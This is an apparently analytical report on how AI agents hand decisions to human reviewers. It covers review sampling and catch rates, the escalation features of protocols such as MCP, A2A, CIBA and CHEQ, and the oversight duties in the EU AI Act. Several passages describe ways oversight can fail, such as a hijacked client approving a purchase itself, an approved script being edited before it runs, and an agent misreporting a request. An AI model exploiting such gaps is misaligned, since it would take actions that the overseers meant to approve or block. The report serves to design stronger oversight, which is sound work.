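Choosing more carefully when to request review is the most promising remedy, because it saves time and can raise the catch rate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests requiring approval for high-impact steps and logging low-risk ones to check afterwards. *CURA* used an outside monitor to look for signs of trouble and decide when to call in a more capable model. This happened in 38 runs, and 23 of 70 failures were recovered. Because the help came from a model, these results don't show how well a person would respond to the same alarms. Zhu and Cai caution that the right threshold for involving a person is still unknown, especially when one person supervises many agents.

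Batching related requests saves time because the reviewer doesn't have to look up the same context for each one. If each request takes four minutes, including one to open the supplier's records, ten requests about that supplier take 31 minutes together instead of 40. She may also notice a pattern, such as three invoices of €4,000 for the same order. But batching can delay urgent requests, and a single "approve all" button could let through every error in the batch. The reviewer should be able to reject one item without holding up the others.

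Sampling after the fact suits reversible actions and can reveal errors that the agents never escalated. Suppose 0.1% of the 9,700 unescalated actions are wrong. Checking 100 of the 9,700 each day takes nearly seven hours and has a 10% chance of finding an error that day. Over 30 days, the chance rises to 95%. Sampling is too slow to stop a particular bad payment, but it can show that the escalation rules miss some errors.

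Reviewing an AI's work can be dull and discouraging. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a three-month study of tutors who reviewed AI conversations. A filter helped them choose where to focus and made the task more stimulating, but they still didn't know whether their corrections made any difference. A company can address this by telling reviewers what changed because of the errors they found.

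Second reviewers add many hours of work and help least with the hardest errors. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, a quarter get through. In the load calculation, this would stop 4.5 of the six errors instead of three, but it would take 40 hours of review. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but 8% of those in the hardest task. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would find 94% of the billing defects and 15% of those in the hardest task. If both relied on the same misleading report from the agent, the second would add even less. It makes more sense to save second reviewers for the most serious decisions and have them check different evidence, such as the supplier's order instead of the agent's summary.

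To compare these remedies, a company has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't work out from approval rates and response times. It could add test requests containing known errors to the queue, making sure they can't run even if approved. If the true catch rate is 50%, a hundred test requests will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of it. Telling reviewers which errors they missed might also help keep them alert. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

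## What agent protocols specify

A reviewer can help only if the agent's question reaches her. Within one product, the developer can deliver the question in any way that works. But if a company's booking agent uses another firm's travel tools and deals with an airline's agent, all three systems need a common way to send a question to a person and return the answer. Several protocols already specify part of this, although Sato claims that no standard does.

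These documents use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and "may" for an option. Most of their text about people is only a recommendation.

### Asking for a missing permission in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the program that runs the agent contains a client, and a server offers tools such as fare search and ticket purchase.

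The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already covers one form of insufficient scope. If the booking agent's access token lets it search for fares but not buy tickets, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) says the server should answer an attempted purchase with status code 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the names of the missing permissions. A client acting for a user should then request a wider token from the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. That server consults the user if necessary, and the client tries the purchase again. After a few failures, the client should treat the refusal as permanent.

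This works less well for the €520 ticket. OAuth permissions, called scopes, usually cover a kind of action, and the agent already has permission to buy tickets. MCP lets the server base the required scopes on the details of a request, so a travel company could define a separate scope for fares above €400. But the client should request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before. Unless the new token expires quickly, the agent could then buy expensive tickets for later trips too. MCP also doesn't specify how the authorisation server works, including whether it asks the consultant or her manager.

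Support for all of this is optional, and a client might not pass the refusal on to the user. In February 2026, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that the program offered no way to grant a missing permission during a session (*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, 2026). The user had to log out and go through the consent process again. This is only one bug report, but it shows that even when a server refuses correctly, the user may not be asked to grant the missing permission.

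An agent may also never learn that a tool exists, and so never ask for permission to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the agent's current permissions cover, so an agent that can only search might not see a purchase tool.

### Questions in the middle of a tool call

MCP also lets a server ask the user a question before it finishes a tool call, a feature called elicitation. For example, the travel server could ask, "This fare is €520. Do you want to buy it?" Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, the user can accept, decline or cancel (close the window without choosing). The server might offer a cheaper fare if the user declines, or ask again later if the user cancels. When a purchase is reserved for a manager, the decline option lets the manager explicitly refuse it, which Sato's draft does not.

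The server can ask the user through a form in the client or on a web page outside it. The answer to a form returns through the client, so the server cannot verify that a person pressed "accept". With a web page, the server can check who has signed in. Servers must use the web page for passwords and payment credentials, but may use either for approvals. A company that reserves a purchase for a manager should use the web page, because a faulty or hijacked client could approve the purchase itself through the form.

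Until July 2026, many servers kept a connection open while the user decided. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains why this often failed in large systems. The answer had to reach the same machine that had asked the question, and that machine might have restarted in the meantime. The release of 28 July replaced this method with one that Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes:

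1. The client calls a tool, such as "buy ticket".
2. The server replies that it needs input. It sends the question and usually a block of data recording where it stopped, and the exchange ends.
3. The client puts the question to the user, who may take several minutes.
4. The client makes the same call again, adding the answer and returning the block of data unchanged.
5. Any of the company's servers can check the data and finish the call.

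When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release, the database company Supabase said it would use the method to confirm queries that would delete data and the cost of new projects.

Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent proposes to delete a table of old user records from a live database. The server signs the names of the database cluster and the script, along with the time, and rejects an answer that arrives more than five minutes later. Because the server doesn't sign the script's contents, a colleague could edit the script while the operator was reading the question, and the operator's approval would cover commands they had never seen. Signing a hash of the script, as Schrock's receipts do for payments, would prevent this.

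If nobody answers, the call remains unfinished. This protects the database, but MCP doesn't require the server to notify anyone else, so the agent can stall silently. The pause applies only to that call, so the agent can keep using its other tools, unlike an agent under Sato's hold.

MCP lets the server's developer decide which calls require a question to the user. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. It covers cases where the agent itself is unsure even less well. Servers initiate elicitation, so an agent that can't tell which hotel a traveller means by "the usual" has to ask through its own application. This is easy when the traveller is at the keyboard but harder when the agent is working overnight.

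### Pausing a task in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers work that one agent gives to another. Suppose the company's booking agent asks an airline's agent to rebook the consultant. The airline's agent can reject the task, or pause it by marking it either INPUT_REQUIRED, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as needing more input from the user, or AUTH_REQUIRED. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a caller normally waits until the task ends or pauses in one of these two states. A caller that chose not to wait has to check for updates or arrange to receive them.

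The pause can pass through several agents. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, gives the example of an agent that stops before restarting a payment service. The agent that delegated the work can mark its own task AUTH_REQUIRED, as can each agent above it, until the request reaches a person. Sato leaves open how a pause in one company's system reaches another, but A2A already has a method for this.

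A2A doesn't define what the person's answer permits. The working draft that AGNTCY quotes leaves the scope, validity and withdrawal of an authorisation to the implementer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to A2A. Agents must not treat the change of state alone as permission, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. If the manager approves the €520 ticket and the fare then rises to €560, two A2A products could have different rules on whether they need to ask her again.

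Companies also describe AUTH_REQUIRED differently. AGNTCY's description includes destructive actions that need a person's approval. Google Cloud defines the state as needing authentication, or proof of identity. An example from the software company MuleSoft uses it to send the caller to a second login service. A product that treats the state only as a request for authentication might show the manager a sign-in page when she needs to see a fare.

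An A2A task also has no standard field for the requested action, so the receiving agent has to work it out from the message. A policy engine between the two agents therefore can't reliably apply a rule such as "a person must approve every restart". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the action. The receiving agent could use the declaration only to narrow what the caller may do, since a hijacked caller could declare anything. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

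AGNTCY's access-control software can mark a tool as needing approval. It sends a notification to a person's device showing which agent is requesting which tool, and waits briefly. AGNTCY suggests connecting this to A2A's pause so that an engineer would see both her original objective and the requested action. But the credential that would tie her approval to one task doesn't exist yet.

### Step-up and backchannel authentication

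OAuth has a separate method for checking that a person is present. Under RFC 9470, a published IETF specification, a service can refuse a valid token because the user signed in too long ago or by too weak a method. A bank might require a sign-in with a security key within the past five minutes before it accepts a large payment. The client then sends the user to the authorisation server, which checks their identity again and issues a new token recording how and when they signed in.

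Step-up authentication, defined in RFC 9470, proves that somebody signed in, but not that they approved a payment. The login company WorkOS distinguishes it from MCP's similarly named step-up procedure, which is used to request wider permissions and may not involve a new sign-in. MCP's list of standards doesn't include RFC 9470.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a specification from the OpenID Foundation, lets an agent's software request approval from someone who isn't using the agent. For the Lisbon ticket, the software would send the authorisation server a request identifying the manager, with an optional short message such as "Lisbon, €520". The server would contact her phone. If she approved, the software would receive a token granting it authority. If she refused or didn't answer before the request expired, it would receive an error instead.

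CIBA doesn't pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer. The software requesting approval also selects the reviewer and writes the short message shown to them. The authorisation server therefore has to check that this person is allowed to approve the purchase, and a careful company would show the reviewer the fare from the airline's record.

CIBA helps determine whether a user's confirmation counts as authorisation. Pressing "yes" in an agent's chat window doesn't change the agent's token, so a service that checks only the token can't detect that anyone was asked. With CIBA, pressing "yes" produces a token that the service can verify. The company's other rules, such as the €400 limit, still apply.

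### CHEQ

CHEQ deals most directly with decisions that a rule reserves for a person. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, start with a traveller who discusses business class and coach with an agent at length and then says, "go ahead and book it". The agent wrongly chooses business class, which the traveller can't afford. CHEQ adds a confirmation that doesn't pass through the language model:

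1. The agent sends a booking request to the airline. The airline recognises that an agent is calling, for example from the account it uses, and finds a rule that requires confirmation.
2. The airline replies that it has accepted the request but not yet carried it out. It supplies three web addresses, for the confirmation service, the pending booking and the eventual result.
3. The agent keeps the address for the result and passes the package to the traveller's browser or app.
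4. The traveller signs in to the confirmation service, which fetches a signed description of the booking from the airline.
5. The traveller accepts or rejects it. If they accept, the confirmation service adds its own signature and returns the description, and the airline makes the booking.
6. The agent, which has been checking the address for the result, learns what happened.

The description comes from the airline, so the model can't misreport the request. But the sample description lists only the flight, the date and a price of $1,200, and doesn't mention the cabin. A traveller who didn't know the usual coach fare could confirm the mistake CHEQ is meant to prevent.

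The same method can keep private information from the agent. A bank could offer a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no account numbers or amounts. When the agent calls it, the customer enters these details on the bank's own page, and the agent learns only that the transfer has gone through.

In CHEQ, the airline holds a single booking, whereas in Sato's draft an enforcement point on the company's side blocks every change to the trip. The agent can't get past the airline's hold even if its own company has no enforcement point, but it can still cancel the old flight or buy a seat from an airline that doesn't use CHEQ. CHEQ also works only if the airline recognises the caller as an agent and has a suitable rule. Otherwise, the booking goes through without a pause.

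Rosenberg and colleagues set no deadline for the traveller's answer and do not say what happens if none comes. They also left the signature format undecided in the July 2025 version. They last revised the draft on 19 October 2025, and it expired in April 2026.

### A2H

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agents look people up in a directory. Each person has a "Human Card" listing their role, skills, availability and contact details. An agent contacts someone when its confidence falls below a set level, when an action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its steps. The agent asks for permission, a choice between options or missing information, or gives an update.

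This covers the agent's own doubt more fully than MCP or A2A does. But the agent has to judge its confidence correctly, and the directory search can return someone with the right skill but no authority. In the demonstration, an agent repairing a failing service searches for an available person with the tag "kubernetes", the software involved. It finds Bob, whose card also lists him as an approver, but the search didn't include approval rights, so it could have returned an expert with no right to approve a restart. Liang and colleagues tried the protocol only in this simulated case and didn't measure how often it prevented mistakes.

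### Coverage of the three cases

In this table, "specified" means the document describes how the request begins and what the software does with the answer. "Partly specified" means it describes only part of this.

| Protocol | Scope insufficiency | Policy-mandated oversight | Agent-declared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Specified for missing OAuth scopes, but optional | Partly specified: the server can ask, but its developer decides when | Left to the implementer |
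| A2A | Partly specified: the task can pause, but the answer has no standard meaning | Partly specified, for the same reason | Partly specified: the agent can ask for input, but its developer decides when |
| RFC 9470 | Left to the implementer | Partly specified: a service can require a fresh sign-in, but not approval of an action | Left to the implementer |
| CIBA | Partly specified: a person can grant a token, but something else must start the request | Partly specified, for the same reason | Left to the implementer |
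| CHEQ | Left to the implementer | Partly specified: no deadline and no agreed signature format | Left to the implementer |
| A2H | Partly specified: an agent that gets stuck asks for help | Partly specified: irreversible actions need approval, but other reserved decisions have no trigger | Specified, with the confidence level left to the developer |

Sato's claim is therefore wrong if it means that existing protocols ignore these cases, but more plausible if it means that no widely used protocol requires a person to receive the question or specifies what happens if nobody answers. A2H is a research proposal, and the entry for MCP describes recommendations in an optional part of the protocol.

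### A comparison that found human escalation absent

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols as they stood in June 2026 and found that none supported human escalation, even partly. The five were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. Human escalation was one of six features they rated as supported, partly supported or missing in each protocol.

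Kang and Diponegoro's result depends on their definition of human escalation, which requires a protocol to define the "conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority". They exclude MCP's elicitation because they class it as a request for user input, and they don't discuss A2A's two paused states.

The paper's marking scheme gives partial credit to a protocol that meets part of a definition. Elicitation and AUTH_REQUIRED each supply a mechanism without the conditions, so "partial" seems fairer for both. That would raise each protocol's total from 1 to 2 out of a possible 12. A reasonable defence of the stricter mark is that the user at the keyboard may have no authority over the decision. The consultant can answer a question about her ticket, for example, but her company may want the manager to decide.

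Kang and Diponegoro were also asking a different question, namely whether a group of agents could debate, vote and record disagreement under common rules. In their example, five agents judge whether a system design meets compliance requirements, and the decision goes to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. MCP and A2A have no standard way to express that threshold or choose that recipient. This supports a narrower version of Sato's claim, but it doesn't show that the protocols have no way to involve a person.

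### Why protocols leave so much open

These protocols are mostly meant to let different products exchange messages. By design, A2A leaves each agent's operator to decide who may do what, and MCP doesn't prescribe how an application should present a question. A threshold that suits one company would often be wrong for another. For example, the payment size at which review becomes worthwhile depends on a company's staff costs and error rate.

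Protocol designers also disagree about which component should stop the action. In MCP, the tool server can stop the call, and in A2A, the agent doing the work pauses its own task. RFC 9470 relies on the service that receives the token, CHEQ on the airline, and A2H on the agent, while Sato uses a separate enforcement point. Each arrangement has a reason, since the airline has the current fare, the employer has the €400 limit, and only the agent may be able to detect its own uncertainty. But unless these parties agree on who asks the manager, she may get no request, or three about the same ticket.

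There is a good case for leaving policy out of protocols. HTTP can carry a medical record without defining which doctors may read it, so hospitals and hotels can both use it. Putting detailed rules into a standard too early could also spread bad ones. For example, no published evidence supports the default thresholds in Sato's readiness score for tired reviewers. MCP and A2A therefore give agents a way to ask for human input, and each company decides when agents should use it.

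This is a good argument for leaving the values open, but a weaker one for leaving out the fields for them. A protocol can require every request for approval to have a deadline without choosing the deadline. Neither MCP's questions to users nor A2A's paused tasks have a standard field for a deadline, so the airline's 20-minute limit would have to go into the message text or a custom extension. Another company's software might then show the manager the limit but be unable to act on it when time ran out. A protocol could also require each approval to identify the exact action it covers without deciding which actions need approval.

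### Work at the IETF

The IETF has made more progress on identifying agents than on bringing people into decisions. Its OAuth working group has adopted a draft on Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a program use a web address as its identity. A service can look up the program's details and public keys there, even if the companies running the program and the service have never dealt with each other. MCP already recommends this method. CHEQ needs the airline to recognise the booking agent, and this method would help with that, but it doesn't determine whether a person has to approve the booking.

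Proposals that deal with human decisions are at an earlier stage. No working group has adopted CHEQ or Sato's draft. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, uses existing OAuth methods to cover human oversight requirements and delegation chains. Internet-Drafts last for at most six months, so that version has lapsed. *AI-Auth* (2026), another Internet-Draft on agent authorisation, dates from July and will expire by the end of January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

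## What laws and management standards require

A law could set the rules that protocols leave to each company, including when an agent must stop and ask. The obvious candidate is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but contains very little about when a system must stop and ask. Sato claims that his draft provides the technical specification for that oversight, but Article 14 does not cover many of the agents in his own field, hotel booking.

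### What a person must be able to do

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

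Suppose a company buys an agent that screens job applications, ranks the applicants and emails the ones it rejects. The provider must supply it in a form that enables the recruiter overseeing it to:

- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the agent's output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it;
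- intervene, or stop the agent with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for judgement.

The recruiter can do all five, but none requires the agent to involve her. If the agent can't assess an applicant's foreign degree and rejects the application, the recruiter can override the rejection only if she notices it. Article 14 doesn't require the agent to tell her about its doubt. It also doesn't specify what the agent must do when it lacks authority for the next step, who should receive its question, or what happens if nobody answers before the vacancy closes.

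Article 14 arguably requires an agent to pause before some irreversible actions. The recruiter can't unsend a rejection once the agent has emailed it, so she can decide against it only if the agent waits for her first. This argument seems sound, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 14 contains one explicit checkpoint. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the reviewers don't respond, the deployer can't act. This is policy-mandated oversight in Sato's sense. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

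Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are among the conditions a reviewer needs to judge a request well. Deployers may otherwise organise the work as they like.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, and the European Commission's *Article 13* requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Together, these duties can make a checkpoint binding. If the instructions require the recruitment agent to hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it, a company that switches off the hold is no longer using the agent as instructed. But the provider could instead describe a dashboard and a stop button, which would leave the deployer with no hold to maintain.

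### The Sato draft's legal references

The September version of Sato's draft links its features to particular parts of the Act and says companies can cite some of these links in their compliance documents, but several of the links are wrong.

| What the draft attributes to the Act | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Article 14(3)(b): people must understand the system's capabilities and limits | Article 14(3)(b) is about measures for the deployer to carry out. Capabilities and limits are in Articles 13(3)(b) and 14(4)(a). |
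| Article 14(3)(d): a person must review high-risk decisions in specific domains | Article 14(3) has only points (a) and (b). The nearest rule is the two-person check on biometric matches, in Article 14(5). |
| Article 14(3)(e): human oversight measures | This point doesn't exist either. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe these measures. |
| Article 14: automatic logging | Logging is in Article 12. |
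| Article 14(4)(b): oversight must prevent over-reliance | The system must enable people to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. |
| Article 13: transparency about automated processing of personal data | Article 13 is about information for deployers. The description sounds more like Article 13 of the GDPR. |

Some of these are probably numbering mistakes that Sato could easily correct. The reference to Article 14(3)(d) matters more, because Sato uses it to support his list of high-stakes decisions, which includes airline crew scheduling. Article 14 has no such list. A company may have good reasons to reserve those decisions for a person, or another law may require it, but the company can't cite Article 14(3)(d) as the basis for doing so.

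The reference to over-reliance also fits poorly. Sato's readiness score is hidden from the reviewer, so it can't by itself alert her that she is relying too much on the agent. The notice that comes with a forced rest might, but by then she may have approved dozens of requests without reading them.

Sato also describes the pause in his draft as the "stop" capability that Article 14 requires. But the pause begins only when the enforcement point detects one of its triggers, and Article 14(4)(e) is about a person stopping the system. If the recruiter notices that the agent is rejecting every applicant over 50, she needs to be able to stop it herself, even if no trigger has fired. Suspending the wider task would make the enforcement point pause the agent, but a provider would be safer adding a direct stop control.

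Other parts of the mapping are reasonable. Holding a proposed action lets a reviewer decide against it, and a summary of the agent's goal may help her interpret the proposal. Sato's recommendation to keep logs for at least 14 months exceeds the Act's six-month minimum for deployers. The draft could therefore help a provider comply, but the Act doesn't prescribe a protocol, and Sato warns that following the draft may not satisfy any legal requirement.

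### Which agents Article 14 reaches

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover them, and an agent must meet the high-risk requirements only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

A system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I. It can also qualify if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

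| Agent | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books hotels and flights | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list travel booking. |
| Pays suppliers' invoices | Not high-risk | This changes if it also assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. |
| Screens job applicants | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment. |
| Starts chemotherapy cycles | Depends on the product | It is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. |

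The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) make it harder to classify a booking agent as a safety component, because they exclude systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. A booking agent that deals with the public must still meet transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, but these rules don't require it to ask anyone before it acts.

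Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants. This could affect many general office agents, although the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final.

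A company can also take on a provider's duties without developing a model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. An HR department that sets up a general-purpose agent for this could be responsible for technical documentation, a conformity assessment and the design of human oversight.

Adding a person to the process doesn't remove these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft guidelines require human involvement in high-risk systems, and that a system with such involvement is still high-risk. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid the rules by giving one agent the CVs, another the ranking and a third the emails. This approach determines whether Article 14 applies to a chain of agents, but not which of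 them must stop, or whose employee should receive the question when the agents belong to different companies.

### Later dates and missing standards

Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

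These standards can turn a phrase such as "effectively overseen" into something a provider can build and test. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers. A provider can comply without a standard, but then has to work out for itself what is sufficient.

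The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out by then. That standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so it is unlikely to specify when a recruitment agent should pause.

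The draft standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split these subjects into separate parts. The May draft of Part 1 covers only logging (CEN and CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and transparency is now Part 2 (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN, Germany's standards body, published the human oversight draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

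The new part is meant to contain both requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. The scope published by DIN does not mention agents or chains of agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for Article 14 will have to cover systems that take many steps on their own, and they cite public statements in which CEN and CENELEC recognise the problem. But they also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

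A gap in the final text may take a long time to fill. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed some delayed standards to skip the formal vote after a successful round of comments. Comments from that round are then held for the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, a complaint that it omits agents' requests for help might not lead to a change until the second edition.

The quality management standard was published about nine months after its comment period ended in January 2026. Even at that pace, the human oversight standard would not appear until around July 2027, five months before the rules for recruitment agents apply. Providers are supposed to work on compliance throughout development, so many will have to design their oversight before they can read the final standard.

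The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders must pay even to read the draft on human oversight, which costs at least €105.20 in Germany.

ISO/IEC 42105 is international guidance on human oversight of AI systems. A company could use it to design a review process, but it doesn't require an agent to stop, and following it wouldn't give a provider the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

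### The United States and Singapore

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2 in April 2026 to help US banks manage the risks of models, but the guidance does not cover AI agents. As Joshi and colleagues note, a bank is still accountable for its payment agent, but the guidance does not specify when the agent should ask for approval.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its early work in 2026 focused on agents' security, identity and authorisation. That work could help a service establish which agent is calling and for whom, but the service would still need a rule for when a person must decide. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework also applies to agents. Organisations that follow it govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but choose how to do so themselves.

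AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes a more specific control, to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Under this control, an agent without authority to buy a €520 ticket shouldn't buy it. But on that wording alone, the agent doesn't have to refer the decision to a person, so one that blocked the purchase and told nobody would pass.

A joint advisory from US and allied cybersecurity agencies goes further on how to enforce limits. It recommends checking policy at every action instead of once when the agent starts, and keeping a lasting record of what the agent did and on whose authority. An enforcement point could do both. A company that followed this advice could more easily add human approval, because it would already have a point where it can stop an action.

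Singapore comes closer to specifying when an agent should hand a decision to a person. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which asks organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. Its examples include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves.

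The first two examples are close to policy-mandated oversight. A user's spending limit is closer to scope insufficiency, but under Singapore's framework the purchase goes to the user for approval, while under Sato's draft the agent may receive only a refusal. Unusual behaviour resembles Sato's thresholds, because software can detect it even when the agent is confident. The framework is voluntary, however, so a company that defines no checkpoints does not break the law by ignoring it.

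### Why general rules stop short

The EU deliberately avoided writing rules for agents. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act regulates AI systems by what they do and where people use them, so that legislators don't have to amend it for each new design. It therefore covers agents that did not exist when legislators drafted it. But Article 14 gives the recruiter the same five abilities whether the software only suggests a ranking or also sends the rejections. She has time to disagree with a suggested ranking, but may not have time to do so before rejections go out.

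The Act also places its duties on organisations, and many apply before the product is sold. The provider assesses the system, declares that it conforms and writes the instructions. The agent chooses its actions later and may combine them in ways nobody considered. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a full inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects. That inventory would be a natural place to mark which actions need a person's approval, although the Act doesn't specifically require this.

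As with protocols, there are good reasons to leave such choices to deployers. Each deployer knows how many qualified reviewers it has, and a law requiring approval for every consequential action could overload them. Legislators are also slow to revise detailed rules, and in two years an agent that now needs approval for a task may do it more reliably than the reviewer.

But a deployer didn't build the agent and may not know where its judgement is poor. Responsibility can also be unclear inside the organisation. Joshi and colleagues describe companies in which one team owns the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, so when someone challenges a decision, nobody can reconstruct who authorised it.

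A deployer may also have too little reason to pay for review. Suppose 2% of the recruitment agent's rejections are wrong, a recruiter would catch half of those, and checking each rejection costs €5. By the earlier rule, review is worthwhile if

0.5 × 0.02 × L > €5

so L, the loss from a wrong rejection, has to exceed €500. A company with plenty of good applicants might lose only €50 by turning one away, so it would save money by skipping the review. But if the rejected applicant loses €5,000, each check prevents an average loss of €50 to applicants, ten times what it costs.

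A company has good reason to choose its own limits carefully when it bears the loss, as with an expensive flight or a missed meeting, but it can follow its own interests and still have its agent ask a person too rarely when the loss falls on a job applicant, a borrower or a patient. This is the best reason for a law to set some checkpoints itself. Annex III already covers many decisions about such people, but for most of those decisions Article 14 gives a person the ability to intervene without requiring the agent to wait.
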